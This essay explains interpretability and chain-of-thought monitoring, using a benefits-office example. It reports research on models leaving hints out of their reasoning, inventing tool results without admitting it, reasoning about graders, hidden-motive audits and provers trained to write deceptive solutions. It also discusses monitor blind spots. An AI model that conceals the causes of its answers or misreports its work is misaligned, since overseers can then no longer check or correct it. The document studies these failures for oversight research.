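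Cammarata's preliminary estimate for a newer model, Qwen3-32B, is about 90 per cent. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *I Can See Everything*, calls the work an important advance but warns against reading the figures as a jump from 1.7 to 90 per cent, because they are not comparable. Neel Nanda, who works on interpretability at Google DeepMind, doubts that anyone could guarantee a complete picture, since a neuron with an innocent meaning may do something different in combination with others. This objection would also apply to the misread bonus, where the model connected a sum of money with the wrong period. A dictionary with one entry per neuron would not show which neurons, out of hundreds of thousands, made that connection.

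### Sparse autoencoders and attribution graphs

If superposition is at least partly right, reading an activation means separating the features mixed up in it. A sparse autoencoder is an extra neural network that researchers train for this purpose. It converts an activation h into a long list f of feature strengths, most of them zero, and then rebuilds the activation from the list:

f = ReLU(W_e h + b_e)

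ĥ = W_d f + b_d

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, and each column of W_d is the direction of one feature. In a common version, training adjusts the W and b terms to minimise

‖h − ĥ‖² + λ Σ_i f_i

The first term of this objective is the squared distance between the activation and its reconstruction. The second term penalises the use of many features at once, and λ sets the weight of that penalty. The columns of W_d must keep a fixed length, because otherwise training could lower the penalty by shrinking the feature strengths and lengthening the columns to compensate, without using fewer features.

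The training objective doesn't concern meaning, so a person or another model labels each feature after training by looking at the passages where it is strongest. Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, point out two weaknesses in this procedure. Training doesn't favour a readable set of features over an unreadable one. And the usual test of a label, how well it predicts where the feature will be active, doesn't distinguish what the feature does from what tends to occur alongside it. For example, a feature labelled "monthly income" might actually respond to any sum of money in an official letter.

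Hopes for the method were high in 2023, but many had faded by 2025. *Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques* reports that different teams produced different maps of the same model, and that a feature labelled "God" might respond to any vaguely religious or awe-inspiring text. For practical tasks such as detecting lies, the maps generally worked no better than simpler methods.

Even a good list of features doesn't show how they contributed to one another or to the output. An attribution graph traces these contributions. Researchers at Anthropic asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for the capital of the state that contains Dallas, and the graph contained a "Texas" feature that became active before the model answered "Austin". When they replaced that feature with one for California, the model answered "Sacramento". Šekrst and Geld treat this test as the best standard available because it did not depend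 on the explanation. If the feature had not represented Texas, the replacement would probably have failed.

However, the graph describes a replacement model, which researchers train to imitate the original in a form they can read, so the graph is only as accurate as the imitation. The Dallas test reduces this worry because the original model produced "Sacramento". Each graph also takes a good deal of skilled human work and covers only one prompt. The benefits office could perhaps commission a graph after a scandal, but not one for each of 90 letters per caseworker per day.

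### Turning activations into text

Language models can do some of this reading themselves. An activation oracle is a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. To train it, researchers might take activations from a chatbot with secret instructions to talk like a pirate, ask the oracle what the instructions were, and correct its answer. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) explains that this training works only for questions whose answers the trainers already know. Investigators want to ask about things nobody knows, such as why the model refused a claim, and have to hope that the oracle's skill carries over to those questions.

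Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, who work at Anthropic, published a method in May 2026 that needs no known answers. A natural language autoencoder makes a round trip from numbers to English and back:

1. Researchers run a passage through the model under study and save the activation at one token, from one layer roughly two-thirds of the way through.
2. A copy of the model, the verbaliser, receives the activation in the place where it would normally receive a word, and writes a few short paragraphs about it.
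3. Another copy, the reconstructor, reads only those paragraphs and produces a new list of numbers.
4. The software scores how closely the new list matches the saved activation.

The score is the fraction of variance explained:

FVE = 1 − E‖h − ĥ‖² / E‖h − h̄‖²

Here h is the saved activation, ĥ the reconstruction, h̄ the average activation, and E an average over many examples. A reconstructor that always returned h̄, whatever the text, would score 0, and a perfect one would score 1. Anthropic's autoencoders reached 0.6 to 0.8.

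During training, the verbaliser writes several descriptions of each activation, and an algorithm makes it more likely to write descriptions like those that led to good reconstructions. At the same time, the reconstructor learns to match the original numbers more closely. This process could produce gibberish that only the two copies can use, so the researchers first trained both on summaries of the underlying passages written by Claude Opus 4.5. That initial training alone brought the score to between 0.3 and 0.4. They also added a penalty for departing from the style of the summaries.

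An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes replied in Russian to messages in English. The verbaliser's text suggested that the model took the user for a native Russian speaker, which led the researchers to faulty training data in which someone had translated the prompts into English but not the replies. In another experiment, after the model had read the first line of a couplet, the text already mentioned "rabbit" as the coming rhyme. The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse" in the text, ran both versions through the reconstructor, and added the difference between the two results to the model's activation. About half the time, the rhyme changed accordingly, which is evidence that the model was using the information the text had picked up.

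Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports a harder test. Researchers gave a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku one hidden motive behind dozens of odd habits, such as putting chocolate in every recipe and asking for tips. An AI auditor then had to find the motive without access to the training data that had caused it. The auditor succeeded in 12 to 15 per cent of attempts with the autoencoder and in under 3 per cent without it, even when it had other interpretability tools. The researchers knew that this model had a hidden motive. In a real audit nobody would know whether there was one, and at this success rate an auditor's failure to find a motive would provide very little reassurance that none existed.

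### A good score for false text

A high reconstruction score shows that the text contains enough information to rebuild the activation, but the text can still be false. If a witness points out "the tall man in the red hat, the one who works at the bank", a listener can find the right man even if that man has never worked at a bank. Šekrst and Geld's central objection is that the score measures whether a description identifies an activation, not whether it explains what the activation does.

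*How robust are natural language autoencoders* shows that an autoencoder's score can be a poor guide to the accuracy of its text. The experimenters trained two autoencoders on the small model Qwen2.5-7B. Claude wrote the starting summaries for both, normally for one and with instructions to make every statement false for the other. After training, the normal version scored 0.70 and the version that started from falsehoods scored 0.68, although 99.3 per cent of the claims in the latter's text did not fit the passage it was supposed to describe. The normal version was also mostly inaccurate, and the share of its claims that fit the passage fell from 21 per cent to 7.6 per cent during reinforcement learning.

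A likely reason is that the last paragraph nearly always quotes the final word of the passage correctly, and that word accounts for most of the reconstruction score. An autoencoder that started from last paragraphs alone still scored 0.67. The experiment used a small, dated model and little data. Anthropic's autoencoder for Opus 4.6 was far more accurate. Its claims fitted the passage 64 per cent of the time when they concerned the theme, 28 per cent for a person or thing, and 24 per cent for a detail. Yet its reconstruction score was lower, at 0.61, which is another reason not to treat the score as a measure of truth.

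In *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, Denamganaï (2026) tested separately whether descriptions identify an activation and whether they are accurate, using the reconstructor as a stand-in for a human reader. True descriptions of an activation beat descriptions of other activations in all 320 comparisons, but they beat fluent descriptions that differed by one false claim only 60.2 per cent of the time. Guessing would give 50 per cent, and with a standard error of 6.7 percentage points the difference could be luck. A private code between the two copies of the model seems not to be the cause, because having an unrelated model paraphrase the text made little difference. The problem seems to be that training never requires a description to rule anything out.

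Anthropic's researchers know that the verbaliser's text can contain invented details. In the couplet experiment, it included the quotation "Wearing my white jacket", which appeared nowhere in the prompt. The researchers therefore read the text for themes and repeated claims, and look for confirmation by other methods. Anyone can check a quotation against the prompt, but there is no comparable record for checking a claim about the model's reasoning. If the text included a claim that the model was treating the bonus as monthly income, the benefits office would have a good lead but would still need to check the payslip.

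Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, built tests in which the right answer was known. In one, the model Qwen3-8B had to look something up with a broken tool, and the researchers kept the cases where it invented a result without admitting it. The verbaliser's text sometimes contained phrases, such as "mock license records", that indicated the result was made up. That warning would be useful to an overseer, because the answer itself looks normal.

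Another test dealt more directly with how a model reaches an answer. The model got a multiple-choice question wrong after seeing a misleading hint, and the researchers tested whether the text showed if the hint had caused the error. They checked this by removing the hint and seeing whether the answer changed. Results stopped improving after the first 100 of 500 rounds of training, and none of the researchers' design changes helped. Bazzani and Mossing suspect that activations may contain little information about what the model would have done in other circumstances. If they are right, the benefits office won't be able to learn from better translation whether the bonus caused the refusal.

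They also found that longer training made the text less informative on some tests, even while the reconstruction score kept rising. They reduced false claims by adding a short final phase in which another model rewarded true statements and penalised false ones. When they applied these rewards and penalties throughout training, the text became vague and full of hedges.

The other limitation is the amount of computation required. Anthropic's autoencoder generates hundreds of tokens for every activation it describes. At 200 tokens per activation, describing a 400-token letter would take 80,000 tokens and cover only one layer of the model. Bazzani and Mossing tried averaging the activations of neighbouring tokens so that one description covers a whole stretch of text. This made fabrications easier to spot when they ran through a long passage, but it blurred information concentrated at one token.

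### From explanation to auditing

*Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques* recounts that after the disappointment with feature maps, researchers stopped hoping to find one technique that would explain everything. Nanda's team at Google DeepMind turned to a more pragmatic approach. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, a talk about that change, Nanda recommends judging methods by how well they perform on testable tasks with today's models.

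Researchers have so far used natural language autoencoders mainly for auditing. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues find them especially well suited to it because the text suggests hypotheses that researchers can test by other means. Anthropic considers them too expensive for large-scale monitoring of a model during training, but they are now a regular part of testing before a model's release. Bazzani and Mossing mention that during the training of Claude Opus 4.8, researchers used them to find cases where the model appeared to reason about a grader, although neither the prompt nor the output mentioned grading.

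These tools are better suited to auditing than to explanation. An auditor can use the text just to choose which conversations to examine more closely, so a false description wastes only a few minutes. An applicant who asks why the office refused a claim, however, is entitled to a true reason. The weakness of such an audit is that it misses some cases, and the auditor can't count them without an independent way of finding them.

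### What developers keep to themselves

All these methods need access to a model's activations. Only the developer has that access for the best-known commercial chatbots, so everyone else depends on what the developer chooses to publish.

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* scores companies out of 100 on how much they disclose about their main models. The average fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025. Part of the fall may be due to changes in the index, which revised its indicators for the first time and added companies such as Alibaba, DeepSeek and xAI. But Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* also describes individual companies as significantly less open than before, with Meta down from 60 to 31. Companies disclosed least about their training data, the computing power they used, how people use their models, and the models' effects on society.

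Stanford University (2025) sorts the 13 companies into a top group with transparency scores of around 75, a middle group around 35 and a bottom group around 15, with IBM in first place. In Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index*, the four companies that sell mainly to other businesses were much more open than the nine that serve only consumers or both consumers and businesses. They scored about five times as many points on the "upstream" indicators, which cover what goes into building a model. One plausible reason is that a bank can refuse to sign a contract until it gets answers, whereas a person who opens a chatbot has no such leverage.

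Much of what developers publish about their models appears in system cards, the reports that accompany new models. The card for Claude Mythos, which Mowshowitz reviews in *Claude Mythos*, covers the model's general capabilities, its ability to find and exploit security holes, and how often it behaves in ways its makers did not intend. This is far more than most software companies tell their customers, but the developer wrote the card and chose most of the tests. Mowshowitz says he is taking Anthropic's word on the security findings, partly because the outside firms involved would soon have exposed a false claim. A system card is also unlikely to mention payslips, so the benefits office would have to test for that weakness itself.

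An outside reviewer with access to confidential material can check more. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, published such a review in October 2026. Anthropic had claimed in a risk report that, as of July, the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models (those that pursue aims their developers did not intend) was low. METR's best guess was that this was correct, mainly because the models were not yet capable enough, and much less because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. It called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". In a heading in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz says that METR questions the methodology but affirms that the risk is low.

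Anthropic left some examples out of the public version of the report, and these led METR to think that the company's monitoring, one of its safeguards, was weaker than the public evidence suggested. They did not overturn the conclusion that the risk was low. Readers of the public report could not have corrected their view of the monitoring, or known from the report that they needed to.

Withheld material does not always matter this much. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, states that, except where noted, the redactions removed nothing important to its conclusions. But a later METR report on how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic, quoted by Mowshowitz in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, states that the public version omits some of the findings that most informed METR's conclusions about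 risk. Developers can have good reasons for secrecy, because a detailed description of a monitor's blind spots would help people get past it. A notice of this kind is a reasonable compromise, since it at least lets readers know how far they can rely on the public version.

### What an ordinary user gets

In *AI Transparency in the Age of LLMs* (2023), Q. Vera Liao and Jennifer Wortman Vaughan argue that transparency has to start from the people who need it, because different audiences need different information for different purposes. An engineer looking for a fault can use activations. A regulator needs test results and some assurance that they are complete. The caseworker needs to know which kinds of claim the model gets wrong, and the applicant needs a reason they can dispute.

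Most of the progress in interpreting neural networks has served engineers. Members of the public can try natural language autoencoders on Neuronpedia, a website for interpretability research. However, Lin and Chanin (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders*, list only two open models there, Gemma 3 27B and Llama 3.3 70B, and warn that the text the autoencoders produce may be wrong. People can't use the site to examine what was behind a reply from Claude or ChatGPT.

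Readable output also brings a danger that the older tools did not, because people who would ask a specialist to explain a table of feature strengths may see no need for one when they read fluent English. Anthropic announced that it had turned Claude's "thoughts" into text, and Šekrst and Geld found press reports that repeated the idea without the technical paper's qualifications. They fear that a regulator will treat such text as testimony, or treat its absence as proof of innocence. Anthropic did say in the announcement, though not in the headline, that the text can be wrong and that its researchers try to confirm what they find.

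The benefits office can test whether the misread bonus led to the refusal without examining the network's internals. It can delete the bonus from the payslip, run the application again and see whether the refusal disappears. Because the model picks its words partly at random, the office should run each version several times. The test doesn't show how the bonus affected the answer, but a caseworker can do it without knowing what an activation is. However, someone has to suspect the bonus first. Most people who wonder why a chatbot gave a certain answer simply ask the chatbot, because that is easier.

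## Can a language model explain its own answers?

Suppose the caseworker asks the benefits model why it refused the claim, and it replies that the applicant's monthly income is above the limit. The model generates this reply the same way it generated the letter, and nothing in that process forces the reply to match the calculation behind the refusal. Its training data contain many refusals with reasons attached, so it could produce a plausible reason for almost any decision.

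The reply may accurately report what caused the refusal, because the model may really have compared that figure with the limit. But it doesn't justify the refusal, because the payslip shows that the figure includes an annual bonus. A model might also refuse a claim because of the applicant's foreign surname and then cite an income that really is above the limit. Anyone can confirm that this justification is sound, but it isn't why the model refused. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) treat explanation and legibility as complementary in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*. An explanation describes how a model reasoned, whether or not the reasoning was right, whereas a legible solution lets a reader check the answer however the model reached it.

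An officer hearing an applicant's appeal mostly needs the justification for the decision, because the refusal stands if the applicant's income is too high. An analyst needs to know what caused the system's decisions in order to tell whether it discriminates or predict which claims it will get wrong next month.

Researchers often look for the causes of a model's answer in its chain of thought, the reasoning text it writes before answering. *CoT Is Not Explainability* (2025) estimates that 244 of 1,000 recent papers that used chains of thought also presented them as a way to interpret the model, as did 38 per cent of 42 papers on medical AI. There is more reason to think that a chain of thought reflects those causes than that an explanation written afterwards does, because the chain of thought is part of the input from which the model computes its answer. But the prompt is also part of that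 input, and details in it can affect the answer without appearing in the reasoning.

### The hint test

Researchers can rarely observe the causes of an answer directly, but they can plant one and see whether the model reports it:

1. They ask a multiple-choice question and record the answer.
2. They ask it again with a hint that points to a wrong option, such as a sentence saying that a Stanford professor believes the answer is C.
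3. They keep the cases in which the model switches to the hinted option.
4. They count how many explanations in those cases mention the hint.

The faithfulness rate is the share of switches whose explanations mention the hint. If a model switches 200 times and 60 of its explanations mention the hint, the rate is 30 per cent. Chance can distort this figure a little. If 20 of the switches would have happened without the hint, and their explanations rightly leave it out, the true rate is 60 out of 180, or 33 per cent.

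The method goes back to a 2023 paper by Miles Turpin and others, *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. According to Young's *Lie to Me* (2026), they planted hints, such as an answer attributed to an expert, which swayed models whose explanations never mentioned them. In 2025 Anthropic researchers tested reasoning models, which developers train to write long chains of thought. Young reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hints that had changed its answer 25 per cent of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 39 per cent. The chains that left out the hint tended to be longer than those that included it, so the omissions were not due to lack of space. *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026) cites cases in which a model wrote that it saw no hints in the question while demonstrably using one.

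Young repeated the test on 12 open-weight models, with 498 questions and six kinds of hint. The models switched to the hinted answer 10,276 times and acknowledged the hint in 69.7 per cent of those cases, ranging from 39.7 per cent for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9 per cent for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Larger models did not do clearly better. Models acknowledged 79.4 per cent of the hints presented as coming from unauthorised access to the answer key, 53.9 per cent of those that cited a professor, and only 35.5 per cent of those presented as the model's own earlier answer. This is a problem for the benefits office, where a prompt is much more likely to contain a colleague's opinion or an earlier decision than an illicitly obtained answer key.

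The rates also depend heavily on how researchers measure them. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8 per cent in this study, nearly twice its earlier result. Young attributes the difference to more explicit hints, a broader definition of acknowledgement and possible updates to the model. The study's rates also varied with the method used to judge the explanations. One method counted a chain as faithful if it contained words such as "the professor believes", and gave 82.6 per cent overall and 97.3 per cent for the professor hints. Another tested whether the reasoning depended on the hint, and gave 69.7 and 53.9 per cent. A single percentage from a hint test therefore means little unless the reader knows how the hint was worded and what counted as a mention.

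In *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, Zaman and Srivastava object that the hint test counts incomplete explanations as unfaithful. A chain of thought has to compress an enormous calculation into a few paragraphs, so it may leave out the hint but describe the rest accurately. In some models, more than half of the chains that the hint test had flagged were faithful by other measures. The objection is fair about the word "unfaithful", but it doesn't help an overseer if the explanation omits what changed the answer.

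*Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) found further evidence of unfaithful explanations without planting hints, by looking for contradictions in answers to ordinary questions. A model might say yes when asked whether one river is longer than another, say yes again when asked the reverse, and give a different argument each time. At least one of those arguments can't be what decided the answer. Reasoning models were more faithful than others in this study, but not entirely so.

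### When a model needs its chain of thought

A model can take in a hint such as "the answer is C" without writing anything down, so there is no strong reason to expect the hint to appear in its written reasoning. METR argued in August 2025 that researchers should think of the chain of thought as a scratchpad rather than a confession. But if a task is too hard for the model to do without the scratchpad, the important steps have to appear there in some form.

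To test this, METR's *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* replaced the simple hints with clues that took work to decipher. One gave the answer as the number of characters in a Latin phrase plus 4,002. The questions were mathematics problems that the models could not solve without the clue or easily guess, so a correct answer showed that they had used it. Of 21,272 runs with clues that required a chain of thought, only three plausibly left out both the reasoning steps and any mention of the clue.

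That result depends on a relaxed definition of faithfulness. Suppose the clue is "7 + 8 * 2", and the model writes that it dreamed it should multiply 8 by 2, and then adds 7. METR counts this as faithful in the relaxed sense because the reasoning includes every step, even though the dream is made up. Under the strict definition, which requires the model to state that it used a clue, models were unreliable even with complex clues. Relaxed faithfulness is often enough for oversight. A second model, which read the question, the reasoning and the answer but not the clue, detected 99.3 per cent of the runs that used one. It also wrongly flagged 3.8 per cent of honest runs, which matters if misbehaviour is rare. If 10 of 10,000 runs were dishonest, a detector with those rates would catch nearly all 10 but raise about 380 false alarms.

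The experiment relied on a rather unnatural prompt to make models use the clues, and this prompt may also have made models mention them more. The researchers wrote it because Claude 3.7 Sonnet otherwise ignored many of the clues more than 85 per cent of the time. They then tried prompts designed to make models hide their reasoning, and the results held up against modest efforts of that kind. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) supports the general conclusion that reading a model's reasoning can reveal far more misbehaviour than watching only its actions and outputs.

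Needing a chain of thought is not enough, however. Bürger, Komorowski and colleagues (2026), in *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary*, gave models hard problems, including the diagnosis of thyroid disease, and kept the cases where a model almost never found the right answer without writing out its reasoning. They then removed one fact about the patient at a time and measured how often the model still got the diagnosis right. The share of correct answers that must have depended on the fact is at least

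R = (p₁ − p₀) / p₁

where p₁ is the model's success rate with the fact and p₀ its success rate without it. If a model diagnoses 50 per cent of cases correctly when it knows the patient's sex and 40 per cent when it doesn't, then sex influenced at least a fifth of its correct answers, and at least a fifth of the chains behind them should say so. On a difficult diagnosis task, the patient's sex influenced at least 19 per cent of the correct answers and another clinical fact at least 24 per cent. The chains of thought almost never named either as an influence.

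The two results are compatible. Deciphering METR's clues took several steps of work on the clue itself, whereas a patient's sex can influence a diagnosis in a single step while the written reasoning is about laboratory values. Bürger and colleagues suggest that a chain of thought becomes reliable only when the influence needs enough consecutive steps of its own. Planning a sabotage probably needs that many, but favouring men for a loan or reading an annual bonus as monthly income probably doesn't. Chains of thought are therefore likely to be more useful for catching elaborate schemes than for finding the inconspicuous errors and biases that a benefits office has to worry about.

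### What could make reasoning text less informative

*Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) describes monitoring as a chain of five conditions, any of which can fail. The most basic is that the model writes its reasoning in text and needs to do so for complex problems. Some researchers are developing models that reason in lists of numbers that they never convert into words. *Does Out-of-Sight Equal Out-of-Mind in CoT Monitorability?* (2026) notes that nobody yet knows how much this change would reduce the ability to monitor a model. Overseers would then have only the methods for reading activations.

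Training is a more immediate risk. If developers reward a model for reasoning that looks well behaved, the model may keep misbehaving but stop writing about it. OpenAI has observed this effect, and its policy is not to grade chains of thought during reinforcement learning. Yet OpenAI's *Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL* discloses that the company graded them by mistake in some training runs for released models, including GPT-5.4 Thinking. OpenAI found no clear loss of monitorability, but could not rule out effects that are harder to measure.

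Anthropic made a similar mistake. Redwood Research, an AI safety research group, reports in *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* that a technical error exposed about 8 per cent of Claude Mythos's chains of thought to the reward function. The error went unnoticed for a long time and also affected Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. Redwood Research argues that it significantly lowers confidence in the model's reasoning text. However, the 8 per cent figure does not show how much damage the exposure did, and OpenAI's analysis suggests that limited exposure does not necessarily cause visible harm.

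Training can also make a model's reasoning easier to monitor. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) describes an extra training stage that rewards informative reasoning. This stage substantially restored monitorability in models that earlier training had deliberately degraded, and it made the behaviour of undegraded models easier to predict on three safety benchmarks. The approach is in tension with a policy of leaving the reasoning text alone, because the reward also shapes that text. Developers who adopted it would have to show that the model had become more open, and had not merely learned to write text that the monitor rates highly.

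### What users see

Even if the original reasoning is informative, most people who rely on a commercial model may never read it. *Beyond Training* (2026) reports that OpenAI, for safety reasons, provides only summaries of the chains of thought from its reasoning models, up to and including GPT-5.5. Google shows the full text in one of its developer tools but not to software that calls the model. Accounts of Anthropic's practice differ. *Beyond Training* lists a setting that returns the raw text, but *Chain-of-Thought Monitoring Can Be Unreliable in Implicit-Influence Settings* (2026) reports that the Claude 4.5 models returned only summaries, and notes that any outside monitor of those models would also receive only summaries.

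A summary can leave out the real cause of an answer even when the chain of thought includes it. Suppose the chain of thought mentions the cause 70 per cent of the time, and the summary keeps that mention in 80 per cent of those cases. The user then sees it only 56 per cent of the time. When a cause is missing from the summary, users also can't tell whether the chain of thought mentioned it. The results of experiments on raw reasoning, including the high detection rates, therefore show what the developer's own monitors could achieve, and the benefits office can't assume its caseworkers would do as well.

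Relying on the final answer alone is worse than reading the chain of thought. In Young's experiment, words that referred to the hint appeared in about 87.5 per cent of the chains of thought but in only 28.6 per cent of the answers that followed. For GPT-OSS-120B, a model from OpenAI, the figures were 93 per cent and zero. These counts come from a crude keyword search, but the gap is too large for the search's errors to explain.

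There is still a case for hiding the raw text. A company that shows it to customers has a commercial reason to make it polite and presentable, and the obvious way to do that is through training that could make it misleading. A reasonable compromise would be to give the full text to auditors and organisations with a duty of oversight, and give the public summaries labelled as such. Access alone would not be enough, however. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) cites an evaluation in which readers judged whether answers were correct. The benefit of seeing summaries or full reasoning depended on whether the reader could also see the prompt and on how capable the reader was.

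### Can a model observe its own workings?

When a user asks a chatbot to explain an answer it has already given, the model can report what caused that answer only if it has some access to its own earlier activations. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2025) tested whether Claude models have any such access.

The main experiment tested whether a model could detect a concept inserted into its activations. Lindsey recorded the activations when a prompt asked about a word such as "bread" and subtracted the average activations for other words, which left a pattern that represented bread. He then told the model that he might inject a thought, added the pattern to its activations, and asked whether it detected anything. Under the best conditions, Claude Opus 4.1 reported the injection and named the concept in about 20 per cent of trials. In 100 trials without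 an injection, none of the standard Claude models reported one. The successful reports came before the model had written anything about the concept, so it could not have inferred the injection from its own output.

Explaining the set-up to the model seems to have helped a great deal. When researchers simply asked whether it was experiencing anything unusual, only 2 of 50 trials suggested introspection. The model may also have invented details in its successful reports, such as a remark that the thought felt "overly intense".

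In another experiment, Lindsey made the model reply with an out-of-place word, again "bread", and asked whether it had meant to say it. Normally the model called the word an accident. When he injected the bread pattern into the activations from before the reply, the model said it had meant to say the word and gave a reason for having thought of bread. Its claim about its intention depended on a real internal state, although the researcher had put it there, but the reason it gave in the same reply was made up.

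In *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, Lederman and Mahowald (2026) found a similar ability in large open models, but those models often detected that something was wrong without identifying what it was. Their guesses tended to be common, concrete words. According to Macar and Yang, the ability is absent after pre-training and emerges later in training.

Models may get better at introspection, since Lindsey's best results came from the most capable of the models he tested. But noticing a strong artificial signal is much easier than tracing how a bonus on a payslip led to a refusal. The caseworker can use the model's explanation as a suggestion about where to look in the file, but should not treat it as evidence of what happened.

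### Training models to write checkable answers

Since the causes of an answer are hard to recover, a developer might instead train a model to justify its answers in a form that people can check. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024), Kirchner and colleagues at OpenAI showed what happens without such training by rewarding a model from the GPT-4 family only for correct final answers to school mathematics problems. Its accuracy rose, but its solutions grew longer and eventually became largely unintelligible. People who had 45 seconds to judge each solution made nearly twice as many errors as they did with solutions from a less heavily trained version.

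Their remedy is a game between two models. A large model, the prover, writes solutions, and a much smaller one, the verifier, scores how likely each solution is to be correct. The prover earns rewards for solutions that the verifier scores highly, provided they are correct when it plays the "helpful" role and wrong when it plays the "sneaky" role. In each round, the researchers train a new verifier on solutions they know to be right or wrong, including the sneaky ones from earlier rounds, and then train the prover against it. The verifier gets better at catching earlier kinds of errors, so the sneaky prover learns to produce subtler ones, while the helpful prover learns to write solutions that even a weak verifier can tell apart from the sneaky ones.

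The most effective version of the reward was

reward = (2C − 1)(2H − 1)V′ if V′ > 0, and −1 otherwise

C is 1 if the solution is correct and 0 if it is wrong, H is 1 in the helpful role and 0 in the sneaky role, and V′ is the verifier's score minus the average score for the same batch of solutions. If V′ is 0.5, a helpful prover gains 0.5 for a correct solution and loses 0.5 for a wrong one, while a sneaky prover loses 0.5 for a correct solution and gains 0.5 for a wrong one. Any solution that scores below average gets −1, so a correct but unconvincing solution from the helpful prover can get a lower reward than a wrong but convincing one. The researchers chose this design because training worked less well when they put correctness first.

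Over the rounds, people became faster and more accurate at checking the helpful prover's solutions, which by the end were as legible as the original model's. But the method kept only about half of the accuracy improvement that training for correctness alone had achieved, a loss researchers call the legibility tax. In *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, Kim and Lee (2026) give the accuracy in the original results as 60 per cent with the game and 80 per cent without it.

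Kim and Lee avoid the loss of accuracy by training two models. The solver learns only to find correct answers. The translator rewrites each solution so that a verifier can check it, and must keep the solver's answer. In their tests on school mathematics, the solver reached 57.0 per cent accuracy and the translated solutions 56.9 per cent, compared with 22.3 per cent for a single model trained in roughly the original way. But they used small, old models and did not test whether people found the translations easier to check. They also call a translation "faithful" if it keeps the same answer, which is a much weaker standard than reporting what caused that answer. The translator can invent a new argument, so its output is purely a justification.

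Training of this kind also produces a model skilled at deception. In a pilot study that Kirchner and colleagues describe as potentially flawed, people became worse at spotting errors in the sneaky prover's solutions as the rounds went on. The researchers also needed problems with known answers to train the verifier. Parts of a benefits decision have such answers. A letter could list each payment, the period it covers, the monthly equivalent and the limit, and a reader who checked the period would spot the misread bonus in seconds. But there is no known correct answer to whether an applicant had a good reason for leaving a job.

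## Why are open-ended answers hard to check?

Two careful caseworkers could disagree about whether an applicant had a good reason for leaving a job, and both could write a good letter. A letter is much harder to check than a classifier's label because there is no single correct answer to compare it with. A caseworker reviewing a letter has to check each claim, judge whether the reasoning holds together, and then consider what is missing.

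Programs are easier to check in one respect, because people can run them. The office might ask a model for a program that works out monthly income from payslips, then try it on 50 old payslips with known results. Staff don't need to read the code or care which of the many possible programs the model wrote. But tests find only the kinds of mistake they cover. If none of the 50 payslips includes an annual bonus, a program that counts bonuses as monthly income will pass every test.

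### Many good answers

The same request to a generative system can produce several different texts, images or pieces of code, many of them valid. *Toward General Design Principles for Generative AI Applications* (Weisz, Muller and colleagues, 2023) calls this underlying condition "generative variability".

Weisz and colleagues at IBM see it as a strength that a model can produce several different outputs, since someone who wants ideas for a poster is glad to see ten. More attempts also raise the chance of getting at least one good result. Researchers who test models on translating code between programming languages therefore often allow several attempts and count a success if any of them passes the tests. Without tests, the user has to choose the best candidate, which is hard when two differ in only one line out of fifty. If a benefits office generated five letters for every claim, its caseworkers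 would mostly have more to check.

People who design tests for AI models have the same difficulty. One solution is to write down in advance what good work must contain. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) describes a legal test in which the work must meet every requirement of a detailed brief, and a material error such as an invented citation reduces the score to zero. Another solution is to compare answers with each other. Artificial Analysis (2026), a firm that tests AI models, rates their work on tasks from 44 occupations with Elo scores, which are also used in chess and depend only on who beats whom. Comparison needs no list of requirements, but the better of two letters may still state the wrong income. The benefits office would do better with a checklist of the legal basis, the amount, the period and the appeal deadline, but somebody who knows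 benefits law would have to write it.

### Unsteady and uneven performance

A model that answers a question correctly once may get it wrong the next time. OpenAI asked GPT-6.2 Astra, its strongest public model, questions about real spreadsheets and reports, repeating each question five times. The model got 62.5 per cent of the questions right on all five attempts, according to IBTimes UK.

The success rate of a single attempt could be anywhere between 62.5 and 92.5 per cent. It would be 62.5 per cent if the model failed every time on the questions it doesn't always get right, and 92.5 per cent if it got each of them right four times out of five. Someone who tries a question once and gets a good answer can't tell whether the model always gets it right. An office therefore has to keep the letter it sent, together with the prompt and settings, because rerunning the model during an appeal may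 produce a different decision.

A language model's ability also varies from task to task in ways that are hard to foresee, so it is risky for a supervisor to check only the hard cases. A supervisor can do this with a human caseworker, because someone who can handle a self-employed applicant with three part-time jobs can certainly count the children on the form. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) reports that DeepSeek-V3, then a leading open model, answered 2 or 3 in all ten trials when asked how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK". The correct answer is 1.

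Language models used to struggle to count letters, and their abilities are still uneven. In *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, Mowshowitz writes that GPT-6.2 Astra solves extremely hard problems but has extreme difficulty working out what the user wanted. This is one commentator's impression, though he reports that most of the feedback he has seen is also negative.

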